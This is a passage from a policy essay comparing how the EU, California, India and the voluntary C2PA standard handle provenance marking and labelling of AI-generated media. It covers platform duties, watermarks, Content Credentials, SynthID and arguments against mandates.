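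However, the list begins "may include, where applicable", so a platform can choose other measures if they deal with the risk adequately. To penalise a platform, the Commission would have to show that its response to a systemic risk was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that one deepfake appeared without a label. Point (k) also does not mention preserving metadata or reading watermarks, and the rules do not cover smaller platforms. Garina describes the DSA as placing separate obligations on very large platforms that disseminate deepfakes. This is true of the duty to address systemic risks, but the duty to label is considerably weaker than her description might suggest.

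She also points out that deployers can use platforms' labelling tools to meet their own duty under Article 50(4). An agency posting a deepfake on Instagram might switch on Instagram's AI label, so even the deployer's duty may depend in practice on which tools platforms choose to build.

EU legislators expected the two laws to work together. Recital 136 of the AI Act describes the marking and labelling duties as particularly relevant to implementing the DSA, because very large platforms must deal with the risks of synthetic content. The EU's July regulation connects them more closely. If an AI system is built into a very large platform, the DSA's risk assessment and audit become the "first point of entry" for assessing it, and the Commission supervises the system under both laws.

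A regulator can enforce Articles 50(2) and 50(4) without any platform's help, but the Act's wider purpose depends on platforms. The regulator can check compliance with Article 50(2) by generating a few hundred images with a company's tool, compressing and cropping them, and running the company's detector. It can check Article 50(4) by looking at an agency's advertisement. The wider purpose is for people to recognise synthetic content when they meet it, and most viewers will do so only if a platform reads the mark and shows it. For this, the EU relies on platforms' voluntary cooperation and on a flexible duty to manage risk, neither of which requires them to block a video because it lacks a label. The EU's position is therefore between a toolmaker-only mandate and California's firm duties on large platforms.

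### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles AI systems built into very large platforms. It also handles most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT would normally fall to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds an image app on another company's model would answer to a national authority.

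Garina expects legal uncertainty to last until these authorities have decided some cases. The line between a deepfake and ordinary editing, for example, and the scope of artistic work depend on the circumstances of each item. The Commission's guidelines give many examples and should reduce disagreement between countries. But companies had little time to use them, because the Commission published them less than two weeks before the duties began, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) also delayed their formal application until every translation was ready.

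Authorities have had very little time to enforce the marking duty. They could act against new systems from August, but the duty began only on 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market. Cases may also start slowly, because when a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office can supervise, the Office has four months to say whether it will. A request made on 2 December about an older generator might not get an answer until April 2027.

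## The case for limited duties on large platforms: California and other US proposals

California's approach fills the main gap in the EU's by requiring large platforms to keep the marks that AI companies apply and to show viewers what those marks record. Platforms' duties are much lighter than in China, because they don't have to look for unmarked AI content, question uploaders or hold a licence that the state can withdraw.

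An April 2025 committee analysis from the California Legislature pointed out that most people encounter digital content on large platforms, so requiring those platforms to report provenance marks spares viewers from finding and running a detection tool themselves. A platform that only reports these marks will rarely flag real footage as AI-generated, unless someone has forged a mark. This narrower duty may also be easier to defend in court. Courts have blocked a separate California law requiring platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

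The obvious weakness is unmarked content, which California tries to address by marking real recordings as well. The committee described a plan to label AI content as fake, label camera recordings as real, and make platforms show both labels. If enough real footage were marked, viewers would have some reason to doubt a dramatic video without a mark. The committee also thought that camera rules would be easier to enforce than rules for AI tools, because there are few camera manufacturers, while anyone can run open-source AI code.

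### Four laws that work together

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), by Senator Josh Becker, applied only to AI companies with more than a million monthly users. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, added duties for large platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. It also postponed the start of the 2024 act from January to August 2026. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains the delay as a way to align with the EU AI Act.

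On 30 September 2026 the governor signed two more laws. SB 1000 rewrote the duties of AI companies with immediate effect, and AB 2713 rewrote the platform duties that begin on 1 January 2027.

California and Europe influenced each other. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) quotes the chairs of the working group that drafted the EU Code's marking rules, who credited the California act with an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules.

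### Marks and checking tools

The enacted text of SB 1000 on CalMatters requires providers of publicly available systems, now of any size, to put a hidden mark (a "latent disclosure") in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter, to the extent technically feasible. The duty does not cover text or minor modifications such as cropping, sharpening or converting a file.

The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. These details should make files easier for investigators to trace than under the EU Code. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The act does not specify a technology, but metadata alone would hardly meet that standard, so many providers will probably need a watermark as well.

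Users of a provider's free checking tool can upload a file or paste a link, and other software can use the tool automatically. The tool must not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned has expressly consented. SB 1000 lets a provider send users to another company's tool instead. That might encourage shared tools, but no rule requires a single tool that covers every provider.

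Becker had to change SB 1000 to accommodate people who use AI to speak. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the June 2026 committee hearing that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. A mark could label their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the hearing, Becker feared that an outright exemption would let bad actors evade the law. The enacted version exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, after which their marks must identify them as such. A company that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the usual amount.

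### Companies that pass models on

Suppose a developer licenses its image model to a photo-app company, which switches off the marking. The original act required the developer to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the process that replaced it:

1. When it grants the licence, the developer tells the app company what the act requires.
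2. If the developer learns that the app company has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. After a notice, the app company has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the model, and to report which it did.
4. If the app company sends no report, or reports that it did neither, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General.

The app company therefore has at most a week from the day the developer finds out. However, the developer has no duty to monitor its licensees, and the process applies only to licensees it can identify, which excludes anyone who downloads an open-weight model anonymously and deletes the marking code. Anyone who then offers the altered system to the public becomes a provider with marking duties of their own. An analysis by the California Legislature gives this as the reason for abolishing the million-user threshold.

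The ban on knowingly hosting systems that don't place the required marks, which starts in January 2027, is meant to deal with open-weight models earlier, at the hosting stage. It is unclear how the ban applies to a file containing only model weights, because the code that writes metadata is usually separate and the act doesn't address this case. A site could reasonably argue that it doesn't know whether a particular upload complies. A user who downloads a compliant system can still delete the marking code.

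Model-hosting sites and licensors fit Kraakman's idea of a gatekeeper better than platforms do, because the act expects them to withhold a non-compliant tool.

### What platforms must do from January 2027

The platform duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services that had more than two million monthly users in the preceding year. A messaging service counts if it lets people send content to more than 100 users at once. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final wording, which requires a platform to:

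- detect whether content carries provenance data;
- tell users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a camera, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data on screen, through a link or as a download;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data, where technically feasible, from anything that users upload, view or download.

Wicks's 2025 law covered data "embedded into or attached to" content, and AB 2713 added data "otherwise associated with" it. The new phrase could cover an online registry record that a watermark points to, so a platform might still have to show the origin of a picture that has lost its metadata.

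AB 2713 also changed the download option. The 2025 law allowed a platform to meet the inspection duty by letting users download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners privately complained that this would encourage piracy, according to an April 2026 analysis by the California Legislature. Users will now download only the provenance data, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

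How much viewers notice will depend on how platforms design the disclosure. A platform must make information about content's origin "clearly and conspicuously available", but the law does not require a caption across the picture. A small icon that opens a panel might comply, and many people would never tap it. Becker expects a "quiet revolution" in which most people see no dramatic change overnight.

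It is also unclear how the ban on knowingly stripping marks will apply. Platforms have known for years that their compression software discards metadata, so they would find it hard to claim that they strip marks unknowingly. They could still argue that keeping the data was not technically feasible for some formats. Courts have not ruled on this because the duty has not yet taken effect.

A large platform in California would have to detect the watermark in the screen recording of the collapsing bridge and show the video's origin, provided the watermark survives and either follows a widely adopted standard or leads to a record that does. In Europe the same platform could ignore the watermark. If the watermark fails, or if the video came from an unmarked open-weight model, California doesn't require the platform to investigate or the uploader to declare anything.

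### Who decides what counts as a standard

A platform can ignore any mark that does not follow or work with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". This limit addresses an industry complaint. The technology trade association TechNet, in its *Floor Alert* (September 2025), urged legislators to reject AB 853, arguing that bodies such as C2PA were still developing their standards and that rigid mandates could undermine this work. The Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill risked "freezing innovation in place".

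The law refers to standards without naming one, so it can adapt as the technology changes. But this also gives the companies that write and adopt the standards considerable influence over what platforms must read. A watermark that only its inventor can decode probably falls outside the duty, however durable it is.

SB 1000 was meant to ensure that AI companies use marks that platforms will read, and it nearly does. It requires providers' marks to work with "widely recognized industry standards", while the platforms' duty covers marks that follow a standard from an established standards body. A format could meet the first test but not the second, so a provider might comply by using a mark that platforms can lawfully ignore. Most large companies will presumably avoid this risk by using the same open standard.

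### Cameras from 2028

Camera duties apply to devices, including phones and voice recorders, that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028. Each device must by default embed a hidden mark that gives the manufacturer, the model and version, and the time, and must let the user choose whether to include it. Manufacturers have to comply only where it is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

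TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in April 2025 that only a handful of devices had the feature and that they knew of no video camera with it. They proposed requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one such product, so that buyers who did not want the feature would not pay for it. The committee replied that Nikon and Leica had already shown cameras could do it, but conceded that no smartphone yet did. Google added the feature to its Pixel 10 phone later that year, which weakens the claim that the rule is infeasible. The cost argument is harder to dismiss for specialised business equipment. Older cameras will stay in use for years after 2028, so a missing mark will be only weak evidence that a video is fake.

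### Why SB 1000 dropped the visible label

SB 1000 removed the original act's requirement that providers offer users the option of a visible or audible label. According to the Senate committee's analysis, critics had warned that visible labels would be easy to fake and might confuse people. The legislature also found that contradictions between a visible label and a hidden mark damage trust in both. TechNet, which called visible labelling unfeasible, welcomed the change.

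ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders on the dark web label real child sexual abuse images as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will turn to other cases first. This is a serious concern, though offenders can type such a label themselves whether or not AI companies offer one.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had sponsored AB 853, objected that visible labels are still the most accessible way for consumers to see where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people.

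CITED is right about accessibility, but the label was optional, so anyone trying to deceive others would have declined it. Dropping it mainly affects honest users who wanted a convenient way to disclose, and providers can still offer it voluntarily. From January, notices on large platforms should partly replace the label, but nothing replaces it on email, small forums or private chats, where viewers will see no sign of origin unless they check the file.

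### What AB 853 lost on the way

Wicks had tried a broader bill in 2024, AB 3211, which died on the Senate floor. AB 853 revived parts of it. A July 2025 analysis by the California Legislature describes a version much stricter than the one that passed:

| Subject | May 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Also included ordinary messaging, advertising networks and web browsers | Social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search |
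| Notice to viewers | A conspicuous label for any machine-readable provenance data | An interface that shows data in widely adopted formats |
| Stripping by platforms | Banned | Banned if done knowingly, where avoiding it is technically feasible, for marks in widely adopted formats |
| Tools designed mainly to remove marks | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Model-hosting sites | May not offer systems without durable marks | May not knowingly offer systems without the required marks |
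| Cameras | Marks by default, plus notices to users, an on-screen indicator and access for outside apps | Marks by default and a choice for users, where feasible |

The most important omission from California's act is probably a ban on removal tools. Unlike China's rules and the EU Code, the act does not restrict the makers of these tools, so a company can sell software for erasing watermarks without breaching it.

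These cuts did not satisfy the opponents. On 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments, the California Legislature still listed TechNet, two other technology associations and the Recording Industry Association of America against the bill. TechNet complained that the bill did not settle whether a platform is responsible for content embedded from another site, or who is liable when someone alters content later. AB 2713 did not settle the embedding issue either. Later alterations seem a less serious problem for platforms, since their main task is to report the data they find.

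The two associations' earlier objection bears more directly on enforcement. They argued that rules for large platforms do not cover fringe services, which are the least likely to respect provenance standards. This is true, and it limits the act's effect on determined forgers. But a fake usually needs a large audience to influence an election, and the act's rules will cover copies that reach a large platform with their marks intact.

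By June 2026 TechNet had moved to supporting SB 1000 if legislators amended it. It asked for an exemption for business customers, more freedom to use data from the checking tools, and direct duties for licensees. The final text has no business exemption and keeps strict limits on data, but it makes licensees responsible for their own compliance.

### Penalties and the people to enforce them

The act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, platform or camera maker, but the act does not list model-hosting sites or licensees in this daily rule. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and if they win, the defendant also pays their legal costs.

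If courts count violations only by the day, a platform that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, far below the EU's maximum fines. That amount could worry a small developer but would barely affect a company the size of Meta. Prosecutors might argue that every unmarked image is a separate violation, which would greatly raise the total, but the act does not specify this.

California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing AB 853 would require two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary, at a cost of $1 million a year or less. An investigator could test compliance without inspecting millions of posts, by uploading marked files to each large platform, viewing and downloading them, and recording which marks the platform shows and keeps. To enforce the law this way, the state must be able to take a platform to court, but it doesn't need the power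 to license it.

### Congress and the other states

The best-known proposal for similar duties in Congress is the COPIED Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced in 2024 and again in April 2025. It would direct the national standards agency, NIST, to help develop provenance standards. AI toolmakers would have to give users the option of attaching provenance information, and large platforms could not remove it. Because users could decline, the bill would not ensure that most AI content carried this information. The 2025 version went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

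An earlier bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023 from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would have required AI systems to put a clear notice and identifying metadata on their output. It lapsed with the previous Congress. The main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, instead requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, regardless of any marks on the images.

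Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials to draft legislation overriding those laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

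An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. California's legislators kept working on the rules, and the Assembly gave AB 2713 final approval by 78 votes to 0 in August 2026. That month Becker was still describing an "absence of federal leadership". The threat still matters to platforms, because a company that expects Congress or a court to override the California rules has less reason to invest in meeting them early.

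Other states have begun to legislate too. CITED told California's Senate committee in April 2026 that the Washington Legislature had adopted HB 1170, which mirrors California's original act, including the optional visible label. California has since dropped that label, so a provider serving both states may have to keep offering it for Washington. New York enacted a narrower law in December 2025 requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

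### India's heavier duty

India shows that a democracy can demand much more of platforms. Its government amended the Information Technology Rules in February 2026, effective on the 20th. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must now ask uploaders, before publication, whether their content is synthetic. They must also use technical measures to check the answer, and prominently label anything that the declaration or the check shows to be synthetic. Services that generate synthetic content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another mark of origin.

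An Indian platform would therefore have to ask the person who posted the bridge video whether it was AI-generated and check the answer, even if no mark survived. California's law requires neither step; they correspond to declarations (u) and detection (d) in the formula for China's system.

India's government has leverage over social networks even without a Chinese-style licence. A platform that knowingly fails to act on unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The same amendment cut the time for obeying an official takedown order from 36 hours to three. A platform that fears losing its protection has much the same reason as a Chinese one to label too much, including real footage that its software flags as suspicious.

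## The case for a voluntary open standard: C2PA

C2PA, the industry coalition behind Content Credentials, wants provenance to spread through a voluntary open standard. A camera maker or an AI company can build the standard into its products without paying for it or joining the coalition. C2PA's technical specification gives the aim as "global, opt-in, adoption".

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the authentication company Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. A sister organisation, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), promotes the standard and publishes open-source tools for it. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the CAI argues that only an open specification could have solved the problem. A news photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a newsroom's publishing system and a social network, usually from four different companies, so a record that only one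 company's products can read would have little use.

The voluntary principle extends to the signed metadata, which IPTC (2026) calls "removable by design" because many tools have legitimate reasons to discard it, and forcing it to stay might reduce compatibility and users' control. News organisations may need to remove a location or exact time that could expose a source. IPTC advises publishers to remove all existing records before publication and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. A strict legal ban on removing marks would need an exception to allow this.

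### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a real flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when and how it made the picture. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion and lets companies add their own. Every record must include two of the standard kinds. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to its file.

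C2PA calls this tie a hard binding. It uses a hash, a short number that the camera calculates from the file's data. Changing any of that data produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another picture with the same number. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record, because a record could not contain its own hash.

The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate, signed by an issuer, states whose key it is. A higher issuer may have signed that issuer's own certificate, so checking software follows the chain upwards until it reaches an issuer on the trust list that C2PA maintains. Web browsers check secure websites in much the same way.

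Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one if somebody steals the key. The camera therefore gets a signed time stamp from an independent service, so that anyone checking the photo years later can confirm that the certificate was valid when the camera used it. If the camera is offline, C2PA allows software to add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired.

When an editor in the newsroom crops the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the camera's record. Editing software that supports the standard therefore writes a new record with a new hash and keeps the camera's record inside it as an "ingredient". An ingredient can be the earlier version of the picture, another image pasted into it, or an input such as the prompt for an AI tool. The software checks each ingredient and stores the result, so a later viewer can see whether the camera's record was intact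 when the editor opened the file. If somebody had edited the picture before then in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history would have a gap, and the viewer would have to rely on whoever signed the latest record.

### What a checker can conclude

Software that checks a provenance record gives one of several results. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" record, which is intact but may come from an unknown signer, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is also on the trust list. The difference matters because a forger can produce a valid record with a homemade certificate.

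If someone changes one pixel of the flood picture and leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. It fails in the same way if someone erases a person from the scene or a website slightly compresses the file. As IPTC points out, the check detects that the file has changed but doesn't show whether the change was malicious or innocent.

If a file has no record, the software reports that it found none. Either the tool that made the file did not support the standard or something later removed the record. C2PA advises people to treat such files cautiously. The NSA and its allied agencies, however, advise that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since makers may withhold information for privacy or lack the technology. Their advice is more sensible as long as most real photographs have no record.

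A forger could display an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a signing camera. The hash would match, the signature would be genuine and the signer would be on the trust list, so the software would report a trusted record of a photograph taken with a camera. That record would be accurate even though the flood never happened. A camera could add depth measurements, which would reveal a flat screen, but the two compulsory assertions do not include them. A viewer who takes "captured with a camera" to mean "this happened" might trust the signed fake more than an unsigned one.

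The fault can also lie in the camera. Nikon suspended C2PA on its Z6 III in September 2025 over an authentication problem, according to Wikipedia's article on Content Credentials. C2PA began a conformance programme in June 2025 that tests products against two security levels. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

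### Recovering a lost record

C2PA lets makers keep a copy of each record in an online repository in case the original is stripped from the file. A checker can then find the copy from a screenshot, using the identifying number in the watermark or, if there is no watermark, a fingerprint. Because a fingerprint search returns near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

A recovered record is weaker evidence than an intact one. Its hash was computed from the original file, so it will not match a compressed copy or a screenshot, and the checker cannot confirm that nobody has altered the picture since. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original in the repository. Comparing the thumbnail with the picture would expose a watermark copied onto an unrelated image, but the checker could easily miss a small retouched detail.

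Finding the right repository is also hard because C2PA does not run a central one. According to IPTC, the standard makes checking software query every registered watermarking service, the same problem that signatories to the EU Code are asked to solve. C2PA's guidance describes an open watermark that would point to the right service, but as of July 2026 the binding specification did not include it.

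Adobe has published the specification of its TrustMark watermark, so anyone can build a reader for it. IPTC considers TrustMark useful only against accidental loss because attackers can study the specification too. Better protection against deliberate removal requires a secret algorithm, so an open standard has to depend on privately owned watermarks for much of its durability.

### Why honest makers would sign

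Supporters of the voluntary approach would rather prove what is authentic than keep building new detectors to catch fakes. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in a review of Content Credentials for *Infocommunications Journal*, describe the strategy as shifting the burden of proof from viewers to creators. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) argues that identifying authentic, unedited content can be just as important as knowing whether AI made a file.

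Honest creators have their own reasons to sign their media, even if no regulator finds the people who don't. The NSA and its partners observe that if someone consistently signs their media, a forger will find it harder to pass off a fake image of them as genuine. Signing also helps against the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains from being able to dismiss real footage as AI-generated. Artists and companies can use the same records to claim authorship or protect a brand.

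What viewers can infer from an unsigned picture depends on how common signing becomes. Suppose that 10% of the dramatic news pictures on a site are fake, that no fake has a trusted camera record, and that a share *a* of the real pictures arrives with one. Then

Probability that an unsigned picture is fake = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − a))

| Real pictures arriving with a record | Probability that an unsigned picture is fake |
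|---|---|
| 5% | about 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern is general. A missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake until most real pictures have one. Even at 90%, nearly half of the unsigned pictures in the example are real, and many of those would probably come from people with old phones or from witnesses who have good reason to stay anonymous. The share counts only records still attached when pictures reach viewers, so the voluntary strategy also needs platforms to preserve them. Even then, a forger can bypass the system by photographing a fake picture on a screen.

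The strategy also suits news better than it suits abusive images. The target of a fake sexual image gains little if viewers can see that no camera signed it, because much of the harm occurs even if nobody believes the image is real.

### Who has adopted the standard

Leica's M11-P was the first camera with Content Credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023* (2023). Nikon, Canon and Sony have since added them to some cameras, though IPTC says that Leica and Nikon use older versions of the standard and that Canon's system is specifically for news organisations. Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder, released in 2025, signs video.

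Phones matter more for ordinary pictures. Google says the Pixel 10 was the first phone to offer Content Credentials in its built-in camera app, and in May 2026 it announced that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would get them for video within weeks. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds Content Credentials only to images that users edit with AI.

Apple appears to be building its own photo authentication system. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes an unreleased feature that would provide hardware-backed evidence that a picture came from a physical camera sensor. Cult of Mac reports it is apparently not based on C2PA. Photographers would have to switch on a special mode, so ordinary iPhone snapshots would lack this evidence.

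OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe all embed Content Credentials in content their AI tools generate. Publishers have moved more slowly, perhaps because most of the cost is in changing their production systems. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and IPTC signs the images on its own blog.

C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The CAI gives its total membership as more than 6,000, so C2PA's figure may include supporters without live applications. By 14 May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance programme, although more than 120 other companies had expressed interest and there was a queue. Products can use the standard without passing, but C2PA warns that other companies' software may not always read the records these products create.

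A voluntary coalition can also lose members. Twitter, now X, joined the steering committee in 2021 but was not on it when IPTC listed the members in July 2026. TikTok joined later that month.

### The spread of SynthID

SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, is now often used alongside Content Credentials. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and Google (2026) announced in May that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs would adopt it too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the two as reinforcing each other. Apple (2026) announced in June that iOS 27 would add SynthID to images that its AI tools generate or edit. Apple and ElevenLabs had not signed the EU Code by 18 November, so companies can adopt a shared watermark without joining the Code.

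Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in early October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Romero (2026) adds in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models will follow "soon". A file that tests negative may still be AI-generated, because it may come from another company's generator or have lost its watermark through heavy editing.

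Rijo reports that in Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a platform that checked ten million camera photographs would wrongly flag about 10,000. Google has not published an accuracy rate for the public detector.

Marking has grown much faster than checking. Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos in May 2026, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) puts the October total at 180 billion. That is an increase of more than half a billion items a day, compared with about a million verification requests. Most marked items will therefore reach people unchecked unless software checks them automatically. The public detector's terms forbid bulk checking, so a platform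 would need a separate arrangement with Google.

SynthID is convenient partly because one company, Google, runs it, but that is also a reason for concern. Anyone can write software to read a Content Credential. If most AI companies came to depend on SynthID instead, Google would control a chokepoint for detection, and a government could pressure the company without passing a law.

### How voluntary adoption is now

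None of the laws compared here names C2PA as a required standard. However, it supports both kinds of mark that the EU Code calls for, and of the obvious candidates, it best fits California's test for the marks that platforms must read. C2PA's specification itself mentions that regulators might use it to set standards.

The CAI says that regulation did not create its mission, and the dates support this. C2PA published its first full specification in January 2022, and OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024, well before the European and Californian duties took effect. But companies could anticipate those duties, and the CAI acknowledges that regulation "undeniably accelerated" adoption in 2025.

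OpenAI's announcements are more direct evidence of legal pressure. In July 2026, it extended SynthID from images to audio without limiting the change to one region. In October, it extended its provenance work to text, but only in the EU, and gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. This suggests that a company may mark images for its own reasons but still wait for a law before it marks text.

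AI companies serving Europe or California must now mark their output, and C2PA is often the easiest way to do part of this. Camera makers can choose whether to mark recordings until 2028, when California will require new devices to do so by default. Apple's special mode, as MacRumors describes it, would not meet that rule because the photographer has to turn it on. Photographers will still be able to switch marking off, and publishers have no general duty to sign real photographs. A company may use a different technology, but it would first have to persuade platforms and makers of editing tools to support it.

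## The case against mandating provenance

Some opponents of provenance mandates support the technology and object only to making it compulsory. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recommends voluntary labels for all online content, whether a person or a machine made it, using standards such as C2PA. It argues that compulsory AI labels would do too little about disinformation, deepfakes and intellectual property infringement, and that malicious uses need separate measures.

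Civil-liberties groups can be more hostile. Gillmor and Stanley (2024), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, call content authentication technologies "futile". They object to voluntary schemes as well as compulsory ones.

Critics also worry that legislators will promise more than marks can deliver. RAND's commentary *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) warned that hype might be hiding practical problems that had already kept watermarks from being widely used to track content and manage copyright. This limited uptake matters because copyright owners had a strong commercial reason to make watermarks work. *Digital Provenance*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a later RAND piece, "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security", for a similar warning.

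*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the C2PA standard. It analyses the standard's core protocols with formal methods, which test mathematically whether a design can guarantee the properties claimed for it. The paper concludes that the current specifications fail to meet their own security goals, and that relying on them too early may mislead users, platforms and policymakers. A law that assumes the standard works may take years to amend after researchers find a flaw, whereas a voluntary standard can change quickly.

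California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection overpromised when it wrote that social media users would be able to "rely on provenance data to identify trustworthy content". A provenance record can identify the tool that made a picture, but a trustworthy tool can make a misleading picture.

### Who complies

The most common objection is that a mandate binds honest people but not malicious ones. *Beyond Watermarks*, a Council on Foreign Relations article from around the time of the 2024 elections, points out that people can remove watermarks, forge them, or distribute open-source models that never apply them. The article says C2PA "is not intended to solve the problem of online disinformation, and it won't".

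If that is right, a mandate burdens the wrong people. An honest developer has to build a marking system and a checking tool, and an honest newsroom has to explain why it used AI. A forger who avoids tools that mark their output does neither, and the public learns mainly about content that nobody was using to deceive them.

However, malicious people are not always careful. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, from July 2026, describes a viral fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell that was identified by its invisible watermark. Whoever made it had used a tool that marks its output and had not removed the mark. One case cannot show how common such carelessness is, but it does show that marking can expose some malicious content. A mandate would still miss some, and its value depends heavily on how much.

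### Origin, truth and harm

A provenance mandate requires a notice on an AI-generated diagram that correctly explains why a river burst its banks, but not on a genuine photograph of a 2015 flood that misleads people because someone posted it as news from this morning. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* objects that a simple "AI was used" label puts legitimate uses in the same category as deceptive ones.

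Experiments suggest that AI labels hurt legitimate uses. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, reports that Altay and Gilardi linked people's scepticism towards AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. It also describes a study in which Li and Lu tested explanations for AI-generated news images. People responded better when the news organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a disclaimer. But they still trusted the organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs. A newsroom that uses AI to hide a source's face may therefore lose some trust even if it explains why.

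A label's wording also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, describes earlier research in which people correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that it was intentionally misleading.

Wittenberg and colleagues (also summarised in *Unspectacular Feed*) compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. A plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while warnings, alone or combined with the AI label, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. This is awkward for mandates because a platform can add a plain AI label automatically by reading a mark, but somebody has to judge what a post means before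 warning that it misleads, so the more useful label requires more control over distribution.

Two experiments from 2025 tested AI labels on text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most earlier work. Half saw an article with an AI label, and half saw the same article without one. The label made the article seem less accurate, but its other effects were limited.

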